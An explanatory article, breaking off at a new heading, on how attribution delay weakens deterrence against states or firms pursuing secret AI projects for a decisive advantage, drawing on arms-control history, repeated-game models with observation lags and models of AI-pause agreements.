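# Attribution Delay and Deterrence of Actors Seeking Decisive Advantage

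## Why the timing of attribution matters

Attribution delay is the time between the start of a forbidden act and the point when someone knows who is responsible with enough confidence to act. It matters wherever a government relies on deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. A government cannot punish a culprit it has not identified, and a culprit identified late may have used the intervening months to hide the proceeds or, in the extreme case, to become too strong to punish. Writers on AI policy take the extreme case seriously because some expect advanced AI to give its first possessor a lead that nobody else could challenge.

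The forbidden act, or violation, may be an attack, a dangerous release or a secret AI project that breaks an agreement or a declared limit. The defector is the state, firm or other actor that commits it.

### Deterrence by punishment

A government considering a violation weighs what it expects from going ahead against what it expects from holding back. According to Schaub (2009), a threat succeeds if it makes the value of going ahead lower than the value of complying. The deterrer can reduce the benefit of a violation, for instance with defences that make an attack likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Or it can leave the benefit unchanged and add a penalty, which is deterrence by punishment. Most governments use a mixture of the two.

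The added penalty affects the defector's decision only if the defector expects to be identified. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the simplest effect of doubt about the culprit, in which the expected penalty is the threatened penalty multiplied by the chance of correct attribution. If a threatened loss of $100 million has a one-in-four chance of reaching the right party, the defector's expected loss is only $25 million.

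The punisher must also be willing to carry out the threat and still be able to do so. Willingness is the older worry in the literature, since retaliation often seriously harms the retaliator too. Nuclear strategists of the 1950s focused mostly on ability, because a surprise attack might destroy the forces meant to answer it. The magazine editor John Loosbrock, introducing a reprint of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), summed up its thesis by telling readers to measure a deterrent by what would be left after an attack.

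Deterrence depends on what the potential defector believes. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how states prevent aggression, argues that a deterrer's preparations have value only through their effect on the perceptions of the state considering an attack. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for policymakers of research on ordinary crime, similarly concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment shapes behaviour more than any other factor. However, a burglary does not make the burglar stronger than the police, so studies of ordinary crime can show how much certainty matters but not what happens when the offender may become too powerful to punish.

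### From violation to punishment

Several steps separate a violation from its punishment, and each takes time. The first is detection, when somebody learns that a violation has happened or is under way, even if they don't yet know who is responsible. The second is attribution, when investigators establish who is responsible. A government then decides whether and how to punish the defector. Finally, the punishment takes effect, as when a strike lands or sanctions start to hurt. Three intervals matter for deterrence.

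| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution delay | The violation begins | A government is sure enough of the culprit to act |
| Response delay | That government is sure enough | The defector feels the punishment |
| Time to advantage | The violation begins | The defector holds a decisive advantage |

Attribution delay includes the time to detection. If nobody notices an intrusion for a year and investigators then identify the intruder in a day, the attribution delay is a year and a day. The delay also depends on the confidence threshold, which is how sure a government must be before it will punish. The threshold is lower for a diplomatic protest than for a bombing raid.

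A low threshold for attribution saves time but makes mistakes more likely. In 1998, while preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

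Delays in responding are mostly political. Allan Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the technical means of checking on treaties had advanced far beyond the political will to use them, and that political progress, unlike a technical solution, can be reversed almost overnight. Allies may want to see the evidence for themselves, and they may not believe it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that the Reagan administration never persuaded many of its friends that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He also attributes such scepticism to governments finding it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join punitive measures. Meanwhile, the violator keeps whatever it gained. *How to Respond to Russian Violations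 of the INF Treaty*, a War on the Rocks commentary on Russian breaches of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, argued that the idea of arms control requires a response in time to deny the violator any benefit.

### Missiles, intrusions and hidden projects

How long these steps take depends heavily on the kind of violation, and a ballistic missile is the easy case. The United States watches for launches with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they image the whole surface of the earth every ten seconds and can identify a missile's type, trajectory and likely point of impact. The satellites' reports go to the military commands that decide on a response. *Space Based Infrared System*, a brochure from the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, says each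 report includes the launch point, time and direction, and promises enough warning to move valuable equipment and fire interceptors. Detection and tracking must therefore finish within minutes, while the missile is still in the air.

Even a known launch point does not by itself identify who fired the missile. After a Russian-made missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014, satellite data probably helped analysts reconstruct the event, according to CSIS, but they would have had to compare it with other intelligence to suggest who commanded the launcher. A launch from deep inside a hostile country leaves much less doubt about who was responsible.

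Computer intrusions are harder to attribute than missile attacks. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, remarked in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally has no return address. An intruder can also forge the origin of an attack. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea.

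Sometimes the victim does not know there is a culprit to look for. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year. Baliga and colleagues note that during that time the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people, and that European security researchers eventually found the worm.

A secret AI project need not damage anything while it is under way, because the harm lies in what the finished system might do. It has no exhaust plume to detect, as a missile launch does, and no victim with broken machines to report it. Much of the equipment also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, argues that states need much better intelligence to catch treaty violations when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. From the outside, a data centre that trains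 a forbidden model can look very much like one that trains a permitted model or serves ordinary customers.

Attribution in the narrow sense of identifying who is responsible may be the smaller difficulty in such a case. A data centre is in some state's territory and someone pays for its electricity, so whoever finds the project usually has a short list of suspects, although a firm may hide behind a front company and a government may deny that it knew. Most of the delay would then come from finding the project and proving that its work is forbidden.

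### Decisive advantage

The standard definition of a decisive advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom mainly had AI systems in mind, but writers on international politics have since applied the term to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a version in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

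These definitions set a high bar. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since domination may require safety from every existing and future attack. A lower bar is enough for studying deterrence, where an advantage is decisive once rivals can no longer stop its holder or effectively punish it, even if the holder never rules anyone.

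A decisive advantage differs from an ordinary gain because it takes away the victim's power to retaliate. If a state steals the designs of a jet engine, the theft may be worth billions, but the victim keeps its economy, armed forces and allies, and can still retaliate two years later. Delay weakens the threat of punishment, roughly as in formal models that discount a later penalty, and the victim can try to compensate by threatening a harsher one. Once a rival has a decisive advantage, the victim may know exactly who broke the agreement and still have no useful way to respond. Threatening a harsher penalty doesn't help, because nobody will be able to impose it. The victim therefore has to both identify the violator and respond before the rival gains the advantage. The proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance,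 is one attempt to act in time.

It is an open question whether AI could give any state such a position. Patell and Guest stress that the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below disastrous levels, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions if its rival had nuclear weapons. A rival that relied on trade sanctions to punish would be easier to neutralize. Patell and Guest also observe that rivals might see an advantage as temporary and expect to catch up. If the rivals were right, the advantage would only delay punishment, unless the state that held it used the time to entrench itself.

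Beliefs about a decisive advantage can be dangerous even when they are wrong. A government that expects its project to put it beyond punishment is equally hard to deter whether or not it is right. Its rivals may also wrongly fear that the project will succeed, and Patell and Guest warn that states which see a threat to their survival may be tempted into a preventive attack even if the feared advantage is technically impossible.

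### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé worked out much of the underlying argument at the start of the 1960s, when diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and most of the debate was about how to detect secret ones. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* (1961), he argued that detection alone deters nobody, because a potential violator considers whether it will still come out ahead after being caught. Even near-certain detection will not deter a violator that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (Iklé, quoted in Roberts).

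Iklé was pessimistic about most of the possible reactions. He expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget violations. Economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might not want to endanger its long-term policies over a past violation. He divided military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the treaty. Iklé called this bet "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator wins if nobody responds and is no worse off than before it signed if the response is only restorative.

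Punitive measures go further, in that the injured country concludes that the violator is an aggressor, gives up negotiated restraint and rearms. The violator then has to fear a long-term reversal in its military position. Iklé thought this the better deterrent, though the punishing country must make what he called a double sacrifice by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race.

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk later fit his argument closely. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. The Soviet Union built one anyway. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that Soviet leaders expected a response they could tolerate. Those leaders were wrong in the end. The United States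 demanded for more than six years that the radar come down, and prevailed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

Koch and colleagues found no successful deterrence in their four cases. As they acknowledge, however, they chose cases of cheating, so the study cannot show how often the fear of being caught keeps states from cheating. In two cases, Weimar Germany and Iraq, that fear did restrain the violator somewhat.

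Washington could wait six years because a radar does not make its owner immune to pressure. Iklé's punitive measures also take years to work, because legislatures have to vote the money and factories have to build the weapons, and he assumed that the injured country would have that time. A defector that expects to gain a decisive advantage before then has no reason to fear that its gains will later be reversed.

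### Two clocks

Suppose two governments have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size. In January, one of them breaks the agreement by starting a larger project in a data centre that it has registered for weather forecasting. Its scientists promise a decisive advantage in eighteen months. If they are right, the rival government, which does not yet know about the project, has eighteen months to find it, establish what it is and make the punishment hurt.

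In June the rival's analysts notice that the site draws far more power than weather forecasting should need. Some suspect a forbidden project; others think the owners are renting out spare computers. Their minister asks for better evidence. It comes the following February, when an engineer leaves the project and talks, and by March the rival is sure. Its allies want to question the engineer themselves, and they take until May to agree on a trade embargo. The embargo will not begin to hurt until the autumn. In July the project succeeds, and the defecting state tells its rival that the embargo must end.

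If the scientists were too optimistic and the project really needs three years, the embargo starts to hurt more than a year before the project is finished, even though the analysts are no faster and the allies no more eager to act. The defector then has to choose between its project and its trade. It might never have started if it had foreseen this, but in that first January it had only its scientists' promise about how long the project would take and a guess about how long it would be before an embargo hurt.

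## Formal models of punishment that arrives late

Delay weakens a threat of punishment in three ways. The defector cares less about a loss further in the future, it benefits from the violation until the punishment comes, and it may use the time to make punishment impossible. Economists who study repeated dealings between the same parties have mostly found the first two problems manageable. Their results depend on the victim still being able to retaliate, and a decisive advantage takes that ability away.

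### Discounting and interim gains

Discounting means giving less weight to a payoff the later it comes. A government that discounts at 5% a year treats a loss of $100 million next year like a loss of about $95 million today, so a one-year attribution delay cuts the threat by about 5%, and a three-year delay cuts it by about 14%. Leaders who expect to leave office soon may discount far more steeply, but even at 30% a year, a one-year delay cuts the threat by less than a quarter.

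Gains made before attribution usually matter more. If a state earns $10 million a month from forbidden exports and keeps the money after its exposure, deterring it takes a fine of just over $30 million when attribution takes three months, and more than $240 million when it takes two years. The necessary fine grows steadily with the delay, without sudden jumps.

In *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, Kinateder (2009) worked out both effects together in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Three players play the game repeatedly. Each earns 3 per period if all cooperate, a lone defector earns 4, and everyone earns 1 if all defect. The players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next period's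 payoff relative to this period's.

In Kinateder's model, if everyone sees a defection at once, cooperation holds when the discount factor is at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's moves one period late, the threshold for those two rises to 0.414, and it stays below 1/2 however long the delay. It stays this low because Kinateder assumes that at least one other player sees every defection immediately and starts to punish it, which cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2 before the remaining players find out.

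The requirement is stricter without a prompt witness. With the same payoffs, a defector earns 4 until the defection is discovered and 1 forever after. Cooperation then holds if the players give payoffs after the discovery at least a third of the weight they give to payoffs today. For players who discount at 5% a year, this is true for any delay shorter than about 22 years. Ordinary impatience therefore gives little reason to worry about slow attribution.

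### Repeated games with observation lags

The general result behind such calculations is the folk theorem, a family of proofs that sufficiently patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because each has future benefits to lose. Most versions assume that players learn of each other's moves immediately. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) dropped that assumption in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* and showed that cooperation can survive.

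Their proof is easiest to follow when the lag has a maximum length. If players move once a month and news of every move arrives within eleven months, they can treat the game as twelve separate games, one for all the Januaries, one for all the Februaries, and so on. Fudenberg and colleagues call these threads. Players respond to each move only in the same month of later years, by which time everyone knows about it. Each thread therefore runs as if there were no lag, except that a year passes between moves. The discount factor for a thread is the monthly factor raised to the twelfth power. If the players are patient enough, this smaller factor is still large enough for cooperation.

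The paper also covers lags with no upper limit and signals that occasionally never arrive. The players wait long enough that everyone has probably received the signal. Two players can cooperate when signals are nearly accurate, and larger groups can cooperate with noisier public signals if they can exchange messages quickly. Each late signal has to carry a date so that the players know which move it concerns. Fudenberg and colleagues hold the distribution of lags fixed as players become more patient, and they leave open how fast the lags could grow along with patience before cooperation failed.

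Late information can even help cooperation. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) studied partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. They found that when the interest rate is low, shortening the delay in reporting accumulated information reduces the possibilities for cooperation.

An honest partner sometimes produces a bad result. If the other partner punishes every bad result, the two lose much of the value of their partnership by punishing innocent conduct. Partners who receive information in batches can reserve punishment for a long run of bad results, which an honest partner rarely produces. The threat of that one punishment gives each partner a reason to behave well throughout the batch.

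In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) derived a formula for a similar case, in which a firm chooses high or low effort and the public learns the quality of its goods later. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the goods turn out bad under high effort and 40% under low effort, and that cutting effort raises the firm's payoff for one period from 1 to 2.5. With immediate reports, the best average payoff a very patient firm can sustain is 0.5, compared with 1 under perfect cooperation. A one-period lag raises this to 0.75 and a nine-period lag to 0.95.

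Unpredictable lags lower the best payoff in this setting. If each report is equally likely to arrive at once or two periods late, the average lag is still one period, but the best payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.71.

In all of these games, the victim of a hidden defection can punish it later at full strength. The folk theorem extends to games whose circumstances change as the players act, but the extensions that Fudenberg and colleagues cite cover recurrent games, which are roughly those where no move can permanently lock the players into one set of circumstances. These extensions therefore don't cover games in which a player can gain a decisive advantage, because that would lock the players in.

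In a variant of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, a defector who escapes punishment for twelve months keeps its payoff of 4 for ever, whatever the others do. A patient player still cooperates if attribution takes eleven months. If it takes thirteen, the player chooses between 4 for ever from defecting and 3 for ever from cooperating, so it defects no matter how patient it is. Patience gives more weight to later punishment, but in this case none follows, and patience also makes the permanent gain more attractive.

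The argument for batches fails in the same way. Waiting for a long run of bad signals spares the innocent only if somebody can still punish the guilty when the run is complete.

### A race between attribution and advantage

A model with deliberately simple assumptions shows how large a threatened punishment must be when the actor's advantage may prevent it. The model is an original illustration, not a published result.

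The violation begins at time zero. Attribution then arrives at random, at a constant rate m, so the mean attribution delay is 1/m. Decisive advantage arrives independently at a constant rate a, after a mean time of 1/a. If attribution comes first, the project ends and the defector suffers a punishment P. If advantage comes first, the defector gains a prize V and nobody can punish it. P and V are both measured relative to what the defector would have had by complying. Punishment immediately follows attribution, so any real response delay has to be added to the attribution delay. The defector cares only about expected values.

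The condition for deterrence follows in a few steps:

1. The chance that advantage comes first is a/(a + m), and the chance that attribution comes first is m/(a + m).
2. The expected gain from the violation is therefore V × a/(a + m), and the expected loss is P × m/(a + m).
3. The threat deters if the expected loss is larger, which means that P × m must exceed V × a.
4. Dividing both sides by V × m gives the condition P/V > a/m.

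The ratio a/m is the mean attribution delay divided by the mean time to advantage. If attribution takes twelve months on average and advantage takes six, the punishment must be more than twice as large as the prize. If the two times are swapped, it only has to be more than half as large.

The condition does not depend on the discount rate r. The present value of the expected gain is V × a/(a + m + r), and that of the expected loss is P × m/(a + m + r). Because the defector is waiting for whichever event comes first, impatience shrinks both in the same proportion, and the denominator cancels when they are compared.

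It may be hard to find a punishment twice as large as the prize. A government that expects to dominate its rivals permanently may regard the prize as enormous, and most penalties are limited in size. A trade embargo, for example, can't cost a country more than all its trade. But many governments might value dominance much less than they fear losing what they already have. The model takes V and P as given, so it can't show whether a large enough punishment is available.

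Constant rates are also unrealistic because they imply that a project is no closer to success after ten months than after one, and that investigators learn nothing from their early work. The opposite extreme is to assume a fixed time.

If attribution comes after exactly L months and advantage still arrives at rate a, the chance that attribution comes first is e^(−aL). The threat deters if the expected punishment, P × e^(−aL), exceeds the expected prize, V × (1 − e^(−aL)), which rearranges to P/V > e^(aL) − 1. The product aL is the lag divided by the mean time to advantage. The punishment must be more than about 1.7 times the prize when aL is 1, 6.4 times when it is 2, and 19 times when it is 3.

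Discounting raises the necessary ratio slightly here, because the punishment always comes at the end of the lag and the prize comes earlier. With a twelve-month lag, a mean time to advantage of six months and a discount rate of 5% a year, the ratio rises from 6.4 to 6.6.

In the reverse case, the project takes a fixed T months to complete, and investigators may find it at any time, at a constant rate of m per month. The probability of attribution before completion is 1 − e^(−mT), and the condition for deterrence becomes P/V > 1/(e^(mT) − 1).

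When the times of attribution and advantage are both fixed, deterrence depends on which comes first. If attribution comes a day before the advantage, the defector gets no prize, so any punishment deters it. If attribution comes a day after, the defector collects the prize and the advantage cancels the punishment, so even an unlimited threat has no effect. The table gives the smallest ratio of punishment to prize that deters in each case.

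| Timing | Attribution 12 months, advantage 6 months | Attribution 6 months, advantage 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attribution fixed, advantage random | 6.4 | 0.65 |
| Attribution random, advantage fixed | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Both fixed | No threat is enough | Any punishment is enough |

Without discounting, every figure in the table is the odds that advantage comes first. If the defector thinks those odds are even, the punishment must exceed the prize. If it is 90% sure that advantage will come first, the punishment must be more than nine times the prize. The relevant odds are the defector's own estimate, even if its scientists are overconfident.

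A monitoring system that reliably identifies the culprit after a year, but never earlier, is worse for the deterrer than one with the same average delay and some chance of success every month. With a mean time to advantage of six months, attribution comes before the advantage in only 14% of cases under the fixed delay, compared with a third under the random one. Obara and Bhaskar found that predictable lags are better, but in their game a late report still leads to full punishment. If a late discovery is worthless, variation in the delay helps the deterrer because some discoveries come early.

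### Punishment that survives the advantage

The model so far assumes that the holder of the advantage escapes punishment completely. A weaker assumption is that the holder still faces a share s of the punishment, so the advantage gives full protection when s is 0 and none when s is 1. This version also assumes that winning reveals the winner, so the remaining punishment follows at once.

With both events arriving at constant rates, a defector that wins the race now gets V − sP, while one that loses it still suffers P. Multiplying each by its probability and comparing the results as before gives P/V > a/(m + sa). Again the discount rate cancels. In the case where attribution takes twelve months on average and advantage six, the necessary punishment falls as more of it survives:

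| Surviving share s | Smallest punishment that deters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2V |
| 0.1 | 1.7V |
| 0.5 | V |
| 1 | 0.67V |

If a fraction s of the punishment P can still be imposed after a defector gains an advantage worth V, deterrence is possible even when the defector is certain to gain that advantage before attribution. The defector's net payoff is then V − sP, so a punishment greater than V/s deters it. If half the punishment survives, the deterrer needs to threaten more than twice the value of the prize. If a hundredth survives, it needs to threaten more than a hundred times that value, which may not be an effective threat in practice.

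A deterrer can therefore improve its position either by identifying violators sooner or by building forms of punishment that an advantage would not cancel, such as nuclear forces that survive a first strike. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could neutralize a nuclear rival, which amounts to doubting that s would fall to zero. However, a government would not necessarily use a punishment that survives, so P in the formulas has to include the chance that the government carries out its threat. That chance may be low for nuclear retaliation over a secret data centre.

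*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic position. It compares a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a nuclear standoff in which a state considers a first strike. The strike destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π and otherwise brings damage D in return. If the strike has no other downside for the attacker, it is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds D × (1 − π)/π. The same rule about odds applies in the race between attribution and advantage. A strike with an even chance of success requires a prize larger than D, while one with a 90% chance requires a prize larger than only a ninth of D. As the chance of disarming the enemy falls towards zero, the prize needed to justify an attack grows without limit.

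According to the paper, there is "no credible threat of a second strike" in the AGI race, so a potential defector has no retaliation to weigh against moving first. This conclusion depends on a claim about future technology that game theory cannot establish. If the first mover could still face even a modest share of a very large punishment, a potential defector would again have to take it into account.

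### Models of an AI agreement

A few recent papers apply similar reasoning to agreements on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on the use of specially designed chips to verify such agreements, includes a simple model of a state deciding whether to break one first. Continued cooperation is worth 1, and an uncontrolled race may end in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides. The speed of detection affects the state's chance of winning the race that follows, which might be close to 50% if its rival notices quickly and much higher if the state can first build a substantial lead.

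Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. With quick detection, a state that breaks the agreement has a 50% chance of winning, so defecting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, less than the 1 it gets by complying. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 90%, defecting is worth 1.44. The state does better by defecting whenever that chance exceeds 62.5%.

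*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the timing in much more detail. Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause the development of frontier AI, and either may secretly continue. Inspectors discover a secret project at a rate of m findings per month, and a finding is useful only if it comes within a response window of w months. After that, the breakout is permanent and no punishment follows. The chance of catching the defector in time is therefore 1 − e^(−mw), the same expression as in the case of random attribution and a fixed time to advantage.

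In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the other country learns of the breakout, it resumes development, and the resulting open race is the punishment. A defector therefore gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 if caught, about 2.1 times as much. Deterrence then needs only a 32% chance of discovery in time. With a twelve-month window, the average wait for discovery could be as long as 31 months.

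This result is encouraging for anyone who doubts that inspections could be fast enough, but deterring a rational defector is a modest standard. A country that did break out under this level of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors would need about six times as many findings per month to hold the chance of success to 10%. A government might well want that stricter standard if it is unsure whether its rival calculates as the model assumes.

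Gan's main point is that the window shrinks during the pause. Computing power continues to grow while both countries comply, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. In the example, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. An inspection system that finds cheating in ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

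The countries could pay for more monitoring as the window shrinks, but eventually it would cost more than they gain from cooperating. At Gan's assumed prices, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the beginning.

Gan subtracts from the window the time a country needs to restart its own programme, though this time is zero in the example. By the same formula, a response delay of three months would reduce the initial window to nine months and raise the necessary monitoring by a third. With a delay of more than about five months, no agreement would be workable even on the first day.

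The numbers are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the leader's own twelve-month window is an assumption. It is also unclear what a successful breakout means. In the simulation, if the leader waits out the full 36-month pause and the follower overtakes it, the leader regains the lead after restarting and reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The agreement game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before the leader recovers. If the follower's lead is not decisive, the leader can still respond after falling behind, and the model exaggerates the danger of a late finding.

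*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each earn more as their own systems improve and less as their rival's improve. If the better system gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid the risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which the paper calls pacing. Each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed lag, and a firm that discovers cheating responds by racing at full speed. The model does not include decisive advantage.

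A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater builds a larger lead before its rival responds. How much this matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, no matter how short the lag is. At intermediate levels, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a certain limit. At high levels, they can sustain it with any lag, since a firm that raced ahead would endanger its own profits too. Even then pacing is not guaranteed, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium, in which neither would gain by slowing down alone.

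In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the expected damage from a disaster makes no difference to the decision to go first. In that paper's model, waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, as if the rival would cause it anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stay safe if both hold back. Fear of a shared disaster can restrain a potential defector whom nobody would identify in time, but only if the defector believes that its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

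## Formal models of acting before the culprit is certain

A government partly chooses its own attribution delay, because a higher confidence threshold takes longer to reach.

### Speed and certainty

The standard mathematical treatment of this choice is sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The investigator examines evidence as it arrives and stops once it is strong enough, whereas an ordinary statistical test fixes the amount of data in advance. After each new piece of evidence, the investigator calculates how many times more likely all the evidence so far would be if the suspect were guilty than if the suspect were innocent. The investigator declares the suspect guilty if this ratio rises above an upper limit, clears the suspect if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps gathering evidence.

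Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt, so it adds to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A suspicion of 10% means odds of one to nine, or log-odds of about −2.2, while a suspicion of 50% means log-odds of zero.

This example is original, and its numbers are invented. A government initially believes there is a 10% chance that a rival has started a covert AI project. The rival has just started one, and each month's evidence adds 0.5 to the log-odds of guilt, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The rival gains decisive advantage at a random time, after twelve months on average.

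| Confidence threshold | Months to reach it | Advantage has come first | Chance that an innocent rival would ever reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.1 | 40% | At most 1 in 21 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 58% | At most 1 in 171 |
| 99% | 13.6 | 68% | At most 1 in 891 |

The last column follows from a general limit on misleading evidence. However long an investigation lasts, the chance that the evidence about an innocent suspect will ever favour guilt by a factor of k is at most one in k. Raising the probability of guilt from 10% to 70% takes evidence that favours guilt by 21 to 1.

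Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% takes another 3.3 months. A rival that has not yet gained its advantage has a 24% chance of gaining it during those months. In return, the government cuts the share of innocent parties among those it punishes from one in twenty to one in a hundred. The punishment needed for deterrence also grows with the wait. Under the condition for a fixed attribution delay, it is about two-thirds of the prize at the 70% threshold and 2.1 times the prize at 99%.

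Faster evidence helps more than a lower threshold in this example. If each month added 1 to the log-odds instead of 0.5, the government would reach 95% confidence in 5.1 months, and the culprit would gain decisive advantage before then in only 35% of cases. A culprit who seems unlikely at first takes longer to identify. If the government starts with a suspicion of 1%, it needs 15 months to reach 95% at the original rate.

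Real evidence is less regular. Months may pass with nothing new before an engineer defects with the plans, and a defector can plant false clues. Analysts may also count the same leak twice when it reaches them through two allied agencies, and so think they have reached 95% when they have not.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues found that seeking certainty can weaken deterrence even when it causes no delay. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. That attacker privately knows how much it would gain and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees a signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, but the signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

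Retaliation reduces its target's payoff by 1. The defender gains y from retaliating but loses 1 if the target is innocent, for a net payoff of y − 1. It therefore retaliates when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, for example, it must be more than 75% confident.

The defender's confidence about who attacked depends on the signal and on how often it expects each party to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often.

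In one of the paper's examples, the United States faces a single potential attacker, North Korea, and will retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea's gain from an attack is a third as large as the harm it would suffer from retaliation. An attack triggers an alarm three times in four, and a false alarm occurs one time in four when there is no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

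American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack now produces this conclusive evidence a quarter of the time, an ordinary alarm half the time and no alarm otherwise. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But an alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might well have included the snippet. North Korea must therefore be attacking more often for an ordinary alarm to leave the United States 50% confident, the level at which it is willing to retaliate. The attack rate rises from a quarter to a third, and the United States retaliates after one-third of ordinary alarms, down from two-thirds.

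The improved evidence is strictly more informative, since the United States could ignore the snippet and return to its old policy. But it cannot credibly promise to do so. When an alarm comes without the snippet, retaliation looks less justified than it used to, and North Korea knows this in advance.

Better detection can also backfire if it makes identification harder. In another example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure whether Israel or Saudi Arabia attacked it. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough about apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes Iran less sure about apparent Israeli attacks too, and it stops retaliating against either country. Both countries then attack at every opportunity, up from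 80% of opportunities for Israel and 50% for Saudi Arabia.

Three other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. The defender can reduce false alarms, detect more attacks that it can correctly attribute, or improve detection without changing how accurately it identifies attackers.

A defender does better still if it can commit to a retaliation policy before it sees the signal, and all attackers then attack less often. The best policy is usually harsher after clear signals but may be more lenient after ambiguous ones, because once the policy has deterred most attacks, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm. Baliga and colleagues therefore have reservations about a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory.

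A defender might also try to make up for poor attribution by advertising its strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its capacity to retaliate, even if the attacker cannot verify the signal. In another equilibrium, the defender benefits from luring the attacker into attacking more, which would be reckless against an attacker that might need to succeed only once.

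The model of Baliga and colleagues does not include time. The defender receives one signal and responds once, so evidence cannot arrive too late, and any conclusion about attribution delay has to be inferred. A government that expects conclusive evidence next year may treat its absence this year as a reason for doubt, and a defector that foresees this has a year to act. In the model, conclusive evidence at least leads to certain retaliation, but evidence that arrives after the defector has gained a decisive advantage may lead to none.

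### Punishment triggered by a statistical test

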